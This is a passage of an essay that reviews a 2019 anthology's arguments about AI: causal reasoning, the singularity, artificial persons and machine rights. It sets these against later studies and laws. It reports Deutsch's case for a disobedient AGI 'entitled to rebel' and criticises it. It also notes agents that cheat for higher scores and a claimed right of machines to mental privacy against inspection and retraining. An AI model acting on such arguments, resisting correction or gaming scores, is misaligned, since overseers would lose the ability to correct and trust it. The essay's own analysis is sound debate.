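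Lawmakers have also begun to forbid passing off machines as people. California passed a law in 2018, before Dennett's essay came out, that bans using a bot to deceive people into thinking it is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since January 2026, a second Californian law has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also remind users they know to be children of this at least every three hours, and people harmed by a violation can sue. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required since August 2026 that AI systems which deal directly with people make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that break this rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

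These laws are much milder than Dennett's proposals. A company may still give its chatbot a name, a warm voice and a sense of humour, as long as it discloses what the chatbot is. The rules also fit a chatbot talking to the company's customers better than an agent writing to strangers in its owner's name.

Disclosure may not be enough even when people understand that they are talking to a program. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him develop ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

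## Alison Gopnik and Judea Pearl on what learning machines lacked

Dennett thought the AI of 2019 could only rework what people had already thought. Two other contributors tried to specify what it lacked. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies how small children learn, compared the best programs with preschoolers. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that a machine trained only on data cannot understand cause and effect. Seth Lloyd used similar observations to question whether machines would soon surpass people.

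### Spam and the fake journal

In *AIs Versus Four-Year-Olds* (2019), Gopnik asks how people learn so much from so little. Only light and vibrations in the air reach a child, yet four-year-olds know about dinosaurs, machines and other people's beliefs. Aristotle explained knowledge from the bottom up, as patterns that we extract from what we sense. Plato explained it from the top down, saying that we already have abstract ideas and use them to form hypotheses, which we check against what we sense.

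Gopnik illustrates bottom-up learning with junk email in the text that Smithsonian magazine ran as *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*. A program learns from millions of messages that people have labelled as spam or genuine. It finds that spam often mentions Nigeria, Viagra or a million-dollar prize, and that some of these features tend to occur together. With enough examples, it can detect patterns too subtle for a person to notice, such as a certain mix of misspellings and internet addresses.

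Gopnik once received an email from the editor of the *Journal of Clinical Biology*, who wanted to publish an article by her. The email had none of the usual features of spam. But she knew that spammers exploit greed, that some respectable journals now charge their authors, and that her work is nothing like clinical biology. She concluded that the journal was a fake set up to collect fees from academics, and she could check this by looking up the editor. She could recognise a new kind of spam from one example because she had a theory of how spam is produced, which is a generative model of the kind Griffiths recommends.

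By 2019, AI researchers had built strong versions of both methods. Deep learning works from the bottom up, as did the DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from only the screen and the score. It became very good at several games but failed completely at others that people find just as easy. Gopnik's top-down example is a program by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his colleagues that recognises unfamiliar handwritten characters. They gave it a general account of how people draw, one stroke after another, and it worked out which strokes had probably produced each character. It did much better than a deep-learning program given the same data. Its weakness was how much its makers had to build into it first.

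Small children seem to combine the advantages of both. Gopnik's laboratory uses a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right objects on it. If two red blocks start it but a green and a yellow block do not, eighteen-month-olds grasp that the objects have to match, and will then try two objects of the same shape. Children also invent hypotheses that no adult would consider. Gopnik's grandson suggested that a grown-up who wanted to be a child again should stop eating healthy vegetables, because they make children grow up.

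Gopnik thought programmers could learn from two habits of children. Children experiment, and what looks like aimless play is often a good way to collect evidence. They also learn from other people, taking into account how far they can trust each speaker.

One of Gopnik's contrasts has weakened since 2019. Large language models can now learn a new task from a few examples in a user's request, although nobody gave them a theory of that task. But Gopnik is still right that children need far less data. The models acquire this ability by training on trillions of words, while a thirteen-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million.

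Gopnik discusses the fear of AI only briefly. She thinks people should be scared of AI that controls weapons, but adds that "natural stupidity can wreak far more havoc than artificial intelligence". She sees little basis for either apocalyptic or utopian visions of machines replacing people.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl became known in the 1980s for Bayesian networks, which let a program update probabilities as evidence comes in. In "The Limitations of Opaque Learning Machines" he describes deep learning as fitting curves to data. He said much the same in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). Such a program can learn that cocks crow around sunrise, but it cannot determine whether the crowing makes the sun come up, as Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) put it in *AI Can't Reason Why*.

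Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The lowest is seeing, or association, which covers questions such as what a symptom tells us about a disease. The next is doing, or intervention, such as what will happen if we double the price. The highest is imagining, or counterfactuals, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Pearl (2018) explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that answers at one level are not enough to answer questions at the level above.

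Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, and its doctors have given a new drug mostly to the sickest.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases who recovered | 90 of 100 | 320 of 400 |
| Severe cases who recovered | 200 of 400 | 40 of 100 |
| All who recovered | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often. As a prediction this is sound, because a patient on the drug is probably a severe case. As a guide to treatment it is wrong, because the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in mild and severe cases alike. To find out what would happen if everyone took it, Pearl weights each group's recovery rate by that group's share of all patients:

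P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60

The word "do" marks an action rather than an observation. The general formula is P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z, which here is how ill the patient is. The formula gives the right answer only if nothing else affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

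The table does not show whether that condition holds. The same numbers could come from a trial in which doctors assigned the drug by tossing a coin, the drug itself raises blood pressure, and the two rows are patients with normal and high blood pressure after treatment. In that case the totals are right, and the drug cuts the recovery rate from 72 to 58 per cent. The same data can support opposite advice, and only knowledge of what causes what can decide between them. This is why Pearl says that nobody can infer the effects of actions from passive observation, "regardless of how big the data".

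Imagining requires still more, as when we ask whether the drug caused the recovery of a severely ill patient who took it. In the first version of the example, 50 in 100 such patients recover with the drug and 40 without it. The drug may save ten and harm nobody, in which case it caused ten of the fifty recoveries. Or it may harm all forty who would have recovered anyway and save fifty others, in which case it caused all fifty. A perfect clinical trial would produce the same percentages in both cases, so to tell them apart Pearl needs equations that describe how each patient responds.

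Pearl concludes that systems trained on data alone cannot reach human-level AI, and that they also need a model of how the world works. In the draft on Epstein Exposed, he borrows a comparison from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Babylonian astronomers predicted the sky more accurately than the Greeks but had no picture of what was up there. The Greeks had wild pictures, including one of stars as holes in tubes full of fire. Yet it was a Greek, Eratosthenes, who thought of measuring the Earth. Pearl fears that opaque learning machines will leave us like the Babylonians, able to make predictions but without a picture of how the world works.

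Pearl's mathematics is correct, but his conclusion also assumes that a machine learns only by watching. He notes that a child discovers the effects of actions by playing with things, and a program that acts and sees the results can do that too. A program can also learn from books and websites, which are full of clinical trials, explanations and arguments about what might have been, and which record their writers' causal models. In a 2023 interview with *Amstat News*, the magazine of the American Statistical Association, Pearl accepted that he had not allowed for this. He said that a language model can repeat causal knowledge from its training text without having seen any of the underlying data.

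This leaves his theorem intact but makes it much less of an obstacle. If machines need people's causal models as well as data, developers provided an enormous number of those models by training the machines on the internet. Separately, in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) criticises the prevailing faith that the secret of rational decisions lies in the data itself, and asks researchers to treat data as a means of interpreting the reality that produced it.

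He also had a practical complaint, which has held up better. When a deep-learning system fails, its users don't know whether the fault is in the program, the method or a change in the world. He says people accept that one another's brains are just as obscure because other people's brains work like their own.

### Lloyd against the singularity

The technological singularity is an imagined point at which machines improve too fast for people to follow. Lloyd traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s and gives several reasons to doubt it. *Slate* published most of these reasons in an excerpt, *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever* (Lloyd, 2019).

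Lloyd points out that no exponential growth lasts forever. An atomic explosion stops when it runs out of fuel. Processors stopped getting faster in the mid-2000s because the chips were starting to melt, and transistors were becoming so small that current leaked through them. But the dispute is about where growth ends, and it can do great damage first, as an atomic explosion does when it destroys a city. Lloyd expected computers to match the raw power of the brain within a few decades. Developers have since got around the limit on speed by running many thousands of chips side by side.

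He adds that more computing power doesn't by itself make a computer more skilled. Computers improved enormously after 1995, but in his opinion Microsoft Word has only got worse. This is a fair point about programs that people write by hand, which don't improve just because the computer does. But it doesn't apply well to neural networks, which have generally become more capable as developers have used more computing power to train them.

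Lloyd answers the fear that machines will rapidly improve themselves by arguing that education is as slow and hard for computers as it is for teenagers. Training a large model does take months, but its owner can then make thousands of copies that know what it learned, which is impossible with a teenager. Lloyd also wrote that the best chess players were people working with computers. That was out of date by 2019, when a human partner could rarely improve on the best programs.

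Lloyd's strongest argument is that progress in technology is hard to forecast. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In Lloyd's own research on quantum computers, some steps he expected to be easy have turned out to be impossible, and some that looked impossible were easy. This is a good reason to distrust a precise date for superintelligence, but not to prefer a late date to an early one.

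### Blickets for machines

Researchers have since given machines the puzzles that Gopnik gives to children. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) used a virtual blicket detector so that children and programs could face the same task. According to a review by Alderete, Benthall and colleagues in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the learning programs of that time learned the rules they met in training but could not handle new ones. The language models GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the rule from observations.

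Google's chatbot LaMDA did little better. In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), researchers gave it classic experiments from child psychology, and it did worst on causal reasoning. They suggested that learning this kind of reasoning may require exploring the real world, and that language alone may not be enough.

Gopnik co-wrote *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a much larger test. The researchers showed 306 adults a machine and four objects, some of which they called "nexioms" so that nobody would recognise the blicket puzzle. Either of two objects would start the machine for some participants, while for others it needed both. A third of the participants chose their own tests, a third watched somebody else's, and a third proposed tests but saw the results of another person's.

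A rule that needs both objects is harder to find. If either object is enough, a player who tries each of the four alone will find the two that work. If the machine needs both, every test of one object fails, and the player still has eleven combinations of two or more objects to choose from. Earlier studies had found that preschoolers solve this harder kind of puzzle more readily than adults, who tend to assume that one cause is enough.

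Adults did much better when they ran their own experiments. With the harder rule, 69 per cent of those who did identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched and 12 per cent of those who proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. This supports Gopnik's claim that active learning matters, and suggests that its value comes from seeing the results of our own tests.

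The researchers gave the same task to six language models, 24 times for each rule. The figures below count the trials in which a participant or model got both the objects and the rule right.

| | Needs both objects | Either object works |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who ran their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
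| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally fell short of the "top" human participants, but they define these as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules, and when it solved the harder one it needed about ten tests instead of eleven. However, the 24 trials repeat six arrangements four times each, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate people would. The experiment also included no children, who might have beaten both the adults and GPT-5.

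Gopnik's essay makes a stronger claim, that children can change their basic concepts as scientists do in a revolution. Alderete and colleagues came closer to testing this by changing the hidden rule partway through the game. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan (explore, combine, reflect, verify) and added a smaller model to check for signs that a reliable rule had stopped working. Over 1,085 trials both additions helped, and the plan accounted for 94 per cent of the gain in accuracy. But the new idea came from the researchers, who had told the smaller model to look for a change of rule. The additions gave no reliable benefit when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time.

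### Tests of Pearl's levels

The best-known test of Pearl's hierarchy is CLadder (2023), a set of about 10,000 problems. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that even leading models made systematic errors about interventions and counterfactuals, although each problem contained the information they needed. Results on simpler questions were more mixed. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four models on cases where two causes can produce one effect. If a lawn is wet and we learn that it rained, we should become less sure that someone used the sprinkler. GPT-4o and Claude made this adjustment, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not.

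*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that Pearl's claim still held early that year. It accepts that models had improved on questions about interventions, but describes their counterfactual reasoning as weak and brittle. It attributes much of the improvement to fluency in causal language, because scores fell sharply when researchers renamed the variables or used unfamiliar causal structures.

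Newer models make this hard to maintain. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates new problems by computer, so a model cannot have read the answers. Each problem has a story and usually a table of data. In one, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation erodes the soil, and the ground's permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both. A good analyst should notice when the data cannot settle a question and decline to answer.

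The researchers tested twelve models on an exam of 100 questions and on a harder one of 200, almost half of which were counterfactual. On questions with a single definite answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96 per cent in the first exam and 90 per cent in the second. The weakest model, Gemma 4 26B, scored 59 and 47 per cent. The models differed most in how often they declined questions that the data could not settle. In the first exam GPT-6 Astra declined almost all of these, but several others declined only about half, although they answered nearly all the other questions correctly. Every model was also overconfident about its numerical estimates, giving ranges that contained the right value less often than the required 95 per cent of the time. In three quarters of the misses the estimate was sound, but the range around it was too narrow.

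These results contradict the prediction many readers took from Pearl, that learning machines would stay on the lowest level. But neither experiment tests whether a model can, like Eratosthenes, invent a new picture of the world and think of the measurement that would check it. The stories in *CausalDS* state what affects what, and all twelve models could identify the causal structure from the text. In the blicket games, a model has to discover the structure, but from only 32 possibilities.

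### Sprinting robots and folded towels

Lloyd told readers who doubted him to search for "robots falling down", and added that robots could not tidy a room or tie their own shoes. His point about falling has dated badly. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in under nine seconds (Walia, 2026, *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*), faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds.

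Robot hands have been harder to develop than robot legs. In 2024, Google DeepMind showed a two-armed robot tying a shoelace. In October 2026, Kardoudi's *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* described a hand from the Chinese company Agilink that can split strands of silk, thread a needle and stitch, after training with a master embroiderer. Yet that December, DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026) still treated folding a single towel as news. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) calls laundry the real test.

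So Lloyd was right that ordinary housework would be difficult, though his chosen example held true for only five years. A robot that has practised one delicate task with an expert is still far from being able to handle whatever is on a bedroom floor. This gap matters to the argument about risk because, as Pinker pointed out, an AI without capable robots depends on people to keep its power stations running. It matters less for harm that an AI can do through a computer.

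### Large models as cultural technologies

Gopnik has since developed a different account of AI. In March 2025 she, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans published "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" in *Science*. They argue that people should think of large models as closer to writing, print or the library, which let people use what others have learned, than to intelligent agents in the making. They also compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which turn scattered information into something simple enough to act on, such as a price. On this view, we should ask the same questions about large models that we asked about print, such as who gains power from them and what they leave out.

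There is some evidence for this. Alderete and colleagues cite a study in which seventeen language models, including GPT-4, did little better than chance on causal problems that they could not solve by recalling facts. But those models are now old, and an experiment that Gopnik helped run in 2026 fits the theory poorly. In that experiment, GPT-5 decided which object to put on a machine next, which a library does not do, and it solved the puzzles more often than the adults did on average. Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* presents a choice between genuine intelligence and a very sophisticated library, but an AI agent seems to be a third thing, a library trained to act on what it contains.

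Farrell and Shalizi continued the argument in "AI as Social Technology". According to RealClearBooks' *Reification & Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, they trace today's debates to 1990s science fiction, especially to Vernor Vinge, who popularised the singularity. That history may explain the mood in Silicon Valley, but it doesn't show whether the idea is true. It also leaves out von Neumann, whom Lloyd credits with the idea, and Good's 1965 paper.

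The *Science* article is most useful for drawing attention to how a technology can change who holds power without having goals of its own. Print and bureaucracy did this, and large models could too. But a cultural technology can also pursue a task, and Russell's and Tallinn's warnings depend only on that.

### What a missing ability does to the risk

Even if Gopnik and Pearl had been right about everything that machines lacked, their essays give reasons only why danger would come later, not why it would never come. Gopnik writes that AI will not compete with a four-year-old "until" we solve the basic paradox of learning, and she suggests starting by giving machines curiosity and letting them explore. Pearl says that algorithms for reasoning about actions and counterfactuals already exist. Both essays in effect advise on how to make AI more capable, and neither discusses what would keep it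 safe if the advice worked.

Comparing a program with a four-year-old is also a poor way to judge how dangerous it is. Preschoolers beat adults at some causal puzzles, yet adults have far more power. A program that would lose to a child at blickets might be very good at breaking into computers. A system can also be dangerous because it lacks causal reasoning. If it used only the totals in the hospital's table, it would withhold a drug that works, and because nobody could see inside it, its owners might not find out why patients were dying.

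Gopnik has a deeper reason for doubt, since like Pinker she does not believe in a single quantity called general intelligence. Her essay calls small children the best learners in the universe but dramatically bad at planning, and she has argued elsewhere that the two facts are connected. A mind that is always trying new things gets little done, while one that pursues its goals efficiently stops noticing what else might be true. If so, no machine could be best at everything. But this trade-off applies to one mind with limited time. People have to grow out of exploring before they become efficient, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a model and set some to explore while the rest use what they find.

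## David Deutsch, Frank Wilczek and George Church on artificial persons

Gopnik and Pearl described abilities that the machines of 2019 lacked. Three other contributors considered future machines that would have everything people have. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, expects such machines to be people. Frank Wilczek, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, thinks they could be conscious, creative and evil. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, asks what rights they would have. All three expect such machines to exist one day, and are more interested in how people should live with them than in whether they will kill us. But Wilczek and Church advised Tegmark and Tallinn's institute, so they didn't dismiss the danger.

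### Deutsch's premises

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that nobody can copy a new and complicated skill without guessing what each step is for. His example is early humans learning to make fire by watching someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling. Most guesses are wrong, so the learner also has to criticise and replace them. Deutsch takes this account of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. He thinks updating probabilities as evidence comes in is not enough, because it only chooses among guesses that somebody has already made.

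For Deutsch, an AGI is a program that creates explanations in this way. His argument that nobody can build one to obey has four steps:

1. Nobody can know in advance which ideas a new problem will need.
2. A program that can solve any problem must therefore be free to consider any idea.
3. Goals are ideas too, and a thinker invents and revises them while working.
4. So the makers of such a program cannot fix its goals for good.

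Deutsch defended the first step of his argument in a conversation with Pinker on Walker's podcast. He argued that no one in 1900 who was asked how to supply the electricity needed in 2000 would have mentioned uranium, and that a machine built to be unable to think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

Deutsch contrasts an AGI with a chess engine, which programmers have improved by increasingly restricting its search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide to play the most interesting move instead, or invent another game. He concludes that the usual technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped". He wants what he calls a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

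### Does creativity bring disobedience?

The first two steps are convincing, but the third is not. Pinker told Deutsch that he could see why such a machine would need no limits on its knowledge, but not why it would need none on its goals. Deutsch answered that a creative machine in 1900 would have had to choose between steam, chemical and solar power, so it would have needed values that it could change. But these are choices of means. An engineer can give up steam for uranium and still want only electricity. A machine could also consider an idea without wanting to act on it, just as a crime novelist can imagine a murder without wanting to commit one. Olle Häggström (2022), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, told a commenter on his blog that an aligned AGI could think in any way a human can.

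Deutsch also says that nobody can prove, from an AGI's starting state, what it will never think. No general method can predict what every possible program will do, but programmers can still prove things about a particular program. A chess engine that checks each move against the rules before playing it will never make an illegal move, even though nobody can predict which legal move it will choose. A designer might similarly limit what a machine does without limiting what it thinks. Deutsch would say that a person living under such limits is a slave. If the machine is a person, he may be right, but this is a reason to think control is wrong, and he needed to show that it is impossible.

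The AI systems that settled open mathematical problems in 2026 also count against Deutsch's argument, because developers trained them largely on objectives that a computer could check, the technique he wanted developers to drop. Deutsch, who told Pinker that ChatGPT was not creative at all, could reply that a proof is not an explanation, because a computer can check a proof and nothing can check an explanation in the same way. That reply would save his argument but make it less important, since people could then get a great deal of original work from machines without building disobedient ones.

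Today's AI agents disobey in a different way from the AGI Deutsch described. An agent that cheats to get a higher score pursues a goal somebody gave it too rigidly, whereas Deutsch's AGI would be free to abandon that goal.

### Bringing up a machine

Deutsch thinks that forcing an AGI to obey would be wrong and dangerous. He compares building one that can't help playing chess to raising a child who is unable to choose his own path. He argues that such a person would be "morally entitled to rebel", and that sooner or later some would. He told Pinker that a slave revolt was the most plausible way for AGI to cause a catastrophe, though he guessed that people would avoid the mistake. He would give AGIs full human rights and bring them up as members of an open society. Dennett claims that robots would be too invulnerable to punish. Deutsch replies that a copy of an AGI needs hardware to run on,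 so copying is expensive and a fine would be an effective punishment.

The historical evidence for this is weak. People could think for hundreds of thousands of years before they invented much, and Deutsch infers that adults trained children so harshly that they dreaded anything new. He concludes that creativity restricted to a single purpose copes badly with the unexpected, so an AGI obsessed with paper clips would fail. But archaeologists can't tell from stone tools how parents treated their children, and small, scattered groups may have kept losing their inventions. The conclusion also fits poorly with his fear of a revolt, because a mind that can't deal with surprises would struggle to organise one.

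Deutsch trusts upbringing because it works so well on people. He estimates that at most about one child in 100 million becomes a serious danger to society. But children are born ready to form attachments to the people who raise them, and a machine may not be. Unlike children, a hundred million copies of one AGI would also share a single upbringing, so any failure in it would affect them all.

Deutsch denies that AGIs could ever be as far beyond us as we are beyond insects. Any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, so a human brain can think whatever an AGI can, given enough time and memory. But someone doing one operation a second by hand would need about 317 years to do what a processor running at 10 billion operations a second does in one second. Deutsch answers that people will use the same hardware to speed up their own thinking. That would require a much closer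 connection between brains and computers than a keyboard provides, and the AGI might have the hardware first. Häggström called Deutsch "seduced by his own abstractions", which is harsh but fair on this point.

### Wilczek on matter and mind

Wilczek's "The Unity of Intelligence" argues that mind comes from matter and that physicists know the laws matter obeys in the mild conditions inside a brain, so engineers could in principle reproduce whatever a brain does. Since people are conscious, creative and sometimes evil, machines could be too. In the draft on Epstein Exposed, he supports this argument by noting that experimental physicists shield delicate instruments from magnetic fields and the vibrations of passing cars, but have never had to allow for what anyone nearby is thinking. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, a talk published by Edge, Wilczek (2019) states the conclusion as "natural intelligence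 is a special case of artificial intelligence".

This is a strong argument that a machine could behave as a person does. Whether it would feel anything is harder to say, and Deutsch and Pinker disagreed about it. Suppose a surgeon replaces someone's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. Deutsch said that if the person's experience disappeared while the computation continued, experience would have to be something beyond the physical. Pinker thought the material itself might matter, so the person could lose experience as if falling asleep, without any observer being able to tell. Wilczek's experiments can't settle this because they record only physical effects. His argument is also about a faithful copy of a brain, so it doesn't show whether a language model, which works quite differently, has any experience.

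Wilczek then compares brains with machines. He gives machines six advantages:

- **Speed:** a processor can perform nearly 10 billion operations a second, while people stop noticing the separate frames of a film at about 40 a second.
- **Size:** a neuron is about 10 microns across, and artificial parts are approaching the size of molecules, some 10,000 times smaller.
- **Stability:** digital memory can last without fading.
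- **Endurance:** machines don't need sleep, and they don't die.
- **Modularity:** engineers can plug in new parts, such as an ultraviolet camera.
- **Quantum computing:** a machine could use delicate quantum effects that would not survive in a warm, wet brain.

Brains have five advantages over computers. They use all three dimensions, while chips are almost flat, and they repair themselves. Each neuron has hundreds of connections, compared with a handful for each unit of a computer. Brains grow and prune these connections through contact with the world, and they come with eyes and hands that evolution has fitted to them.

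On Edge's page for the book, Brockman quotes Wilczek's conclusion that the machines' advantages "appear permanent" and those of the brain "appear transient". Wilczek argues that the brain's weaknesses come from its materials, since nerve signals depend on chemical changes that can't keep up with electrons. The brain's strengths come from how it is built, which engineers could learn to copy. His figures make the processor about 250 million times faster, not nearly a billion as he says, and they leave out the billions of neurons that work at once, but neither point affects his reasoning.

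Wilczek's timetable has held up less well. He thought the brain's growth and connections would be hardest to match, and expected engineers to need many decades, but not many centuries. Developers worked around the problem with deep learning, which imitates the brain's connections in software on ordinary flat chips. Machines have therefore caught up much sooner in mathematics and programming than in housework.

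Wilczek's optimism depends on the timetable. He doubted that anyone could program morality into a machine, and hoped that people and machines would learn to live together over decades in an "ecology of intelligence". In the discussion after his talk, Seth Lloyd suggested that we practise being nice to AIs before we let them appoint our president. If machines overtake us within a few years, we will have much less time to learn to live with them.

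### Church's many kinds of mind

By using the word "permanent", Wilczek also assumes that brains will stay roughly as they are. Church, whose profession is changing living things, describes in "The Rights of Machines" rodents that scientists have engineered to do better on mental tests, and brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. He thinks organoids could one day exceed the 1.2 litres of a human brain. He expects people, engineered tissue and computers to combine in many ways. In an excerpt from the essay, published in Long Now's *Essays by George Church and George Dyson from John Brockman's New Book* (2019), he suggests worrying less about "us versus them" and more about "the rights of all sentients".

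Church compares energy use to show that biology can still compete. Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used 85,000 watts, while each of its opponents' brains used about 20 and was doing many other things at the same time. Church admits that the comparison favors people, because a brain needs a body that uses 100 watts and takes twenty years to grow up. The draft on Epstein Exposed puts the total at 6 trillion joules, but 100 watts for twenty years comes to only about 63 billion. Six trillion roughly matches the 10,000 watts that Church gives for an American's total energy use. The comparison supports his forecast of variety, since engineers would have little reason to work with brain tissue if chips were better at everything, but it has no bearing on whether a mind deserves rights.

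Church's case for rights relies on consistency. The Americans who declared all men equal in 1776 left out women and people of colour. More recently, a New York court refused to treat two chimpanzees as legal persons because they have no social duties, and Church repeats the objection that this reasoning would also exclude children and some disabled people. He adds that we can't verify the consciousness of a baby or a patient in a coma either. If a machine convincingly claims to feel pain, he asks, why should we deny it rights because its feelings might differ from ours? Church warns that he sometimes describes what may happen without endorsing it, but here he is clearly arguing for a position.

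Church's essay gives too much weight to a machine's statements about itself. We have good reason to think a baby feels pain, even though it can't tell us, because its nervous system resembles ours and it reacts as we do. A language model has learned from people's descriptions of their feelings, so it can produce similar ones whether or not it feels anything. Church also mentions a robot that passed a mirror self-recognition test, but engineers can program a robot to do that.

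Copying also makes equality difficult, because if every copy had a vote, a machine could gain votes by copying itself. Writing for Edge in 2015, Church asked whether a copy of his own brain should have a vote or would be redundant, and suggested that the copy might first have to show that it differed from other individuals.

Church also asks whether machines might fairly demand something in return if we insist on reading and changing their minds. Researchers inspect and retrain AI models to find and correct dangerous behaviour, so giving a machine a right to mental privacy would remove one of the main ways to keep it safe.

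### Rights and human control

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2019) describes a dilemma in *Talk for Notre Dame, November 19*. If people give rights to machines that feel nothing, they will sometimes sacrifice human lives for "empty shells". If they refuse rights to machines that deserve them, they will commit the moral equivalent of slavery and murder. In an earlier paper, *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, he and Mara Garza recommend avoiding the dilemma by not building machines whose moral status is unclear. They also want a machine's appearance and manner to give users an accurate idea of what it deserves. Like Deutsch, they compare the duties of a machine's makers to those of a parent.

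Companies have not followed the first recommendation. In its constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it is not sure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests count morally. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, attacked the document that September. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he calls AIs "internally hollow" and argues that a machine trained to think it may be conscious will come to feel entitled to freedoms and rights. He thinks a machine more capable than all of humanity would already be hard to control, and that this sense of entitlement might make it impossible.

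Suleyman claims that AIs feel nothing and that training a model to think it may be conscious makes it harder to control. He states the first claim with more confidence than the science of consciousness allows. The second needs separate evidence, since it could be true even if AIs feel nothing. Researchers could test it by training two otherwise identical models, only one of them on a document saying it may be conscious, and comparing how they respond to correction and shutdown. In a later essay, which Sina's *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026) reports, Suleyman said that anyone with evidence of consciousness in an AI must make it public at once. This is a sensible demand, and in making it he treats the question as one that evidence could settle.

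Anthropic went further in October with a rule against abusing Claude. Shanklin (2026) reported it on the 8th in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, and it took effect on 12 November. It applies only to "extreme cases" of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Users may still lose their temper, criticise the model or test it. The main penalty is that Claude can end the conversation, and the policy does not explicitly mention banning anyone, according to Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026). Suleyman was not reassured and called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

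The rule takes very little control away from people. Laws against cruelty to dogs have not made dogs harder to control, and a user whose conversation ends can start another. The rule grants no right to refuse retraining or shutdown, which would be far more serious. Deutsch would probably find the rule unnecessary, since he wrote in 2019 that giving humiliating tasks to Apple's assistant Siri might be weird but was not immoral. He and Suleyman agree that the AI they know is not a person. If somebody could build an artificial person, Deutsch would welcome it as a citizen, while Suleyman would not build it.

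Pope Leo XIV objected to machine rights for another reason. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. His objection to machine rights does not depend on whether machines feel anything. Suppose a company sets up an AI as a legal person with $50,000 in assets, and the delivery vans it runs do $2 million of damage. If only the AI is liable, the victims share $50,000 and the company keeps its profits.

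Church expects machines to acquire rights like those of corporations and thinks existing company law offers a guide to who should pay for their mistakes. But company law lets owners limit their losses by putting a risky business into a subsidiary with little money, so following it would not remove the Pope's worry.

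## Daniel Hillis, George Dyson and Rodney Brooks on companies, networks and software

Church looked to company law for a guide to the rights of machines. The computer designer Danny Hillis thinks that companies are themselves artificial intelligences, and that people are already losing control of them. George Dyson, a historian of technology, sees people losing control of computer networks too, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks sees the same loss of control in badly written software. None of their arguments depends on a superintelligent machine, so readers can test them against what is happening now.

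### Companies with goals of their own

"The First Machine Intelligences" starts from Wiener's remark that a corporation can be a machine of flesh and blood. In the draft on Epstein Exposed, Hillis adds that companies and nation states now also consist of databases and decision software. These organizations know more and make more complicated plans than any individual. He thinks they also have goals, which can differ from those of everyone inside them. An oil company may employ only people who care about the environment and still pollute, because it rewards them for profits. When Hillis complimented the head of a large corporation on its disaster relief, the executive replied that the company would do more of it to make the brand more likeable.

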